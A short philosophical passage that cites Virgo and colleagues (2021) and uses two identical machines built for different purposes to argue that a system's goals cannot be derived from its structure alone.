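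Virgo and colleagues (2021) mention that the wider context might decide between interpretations, for example if a designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. Suppose engineers build one copying machine to find food, and another just like it to escape from a predator, using a signal that points away from the danger. If their history determines their goals, the two machines really do have different goals. But they have the same structure and respond to every input in the same way, so we could not derive either goal from the machine alone.
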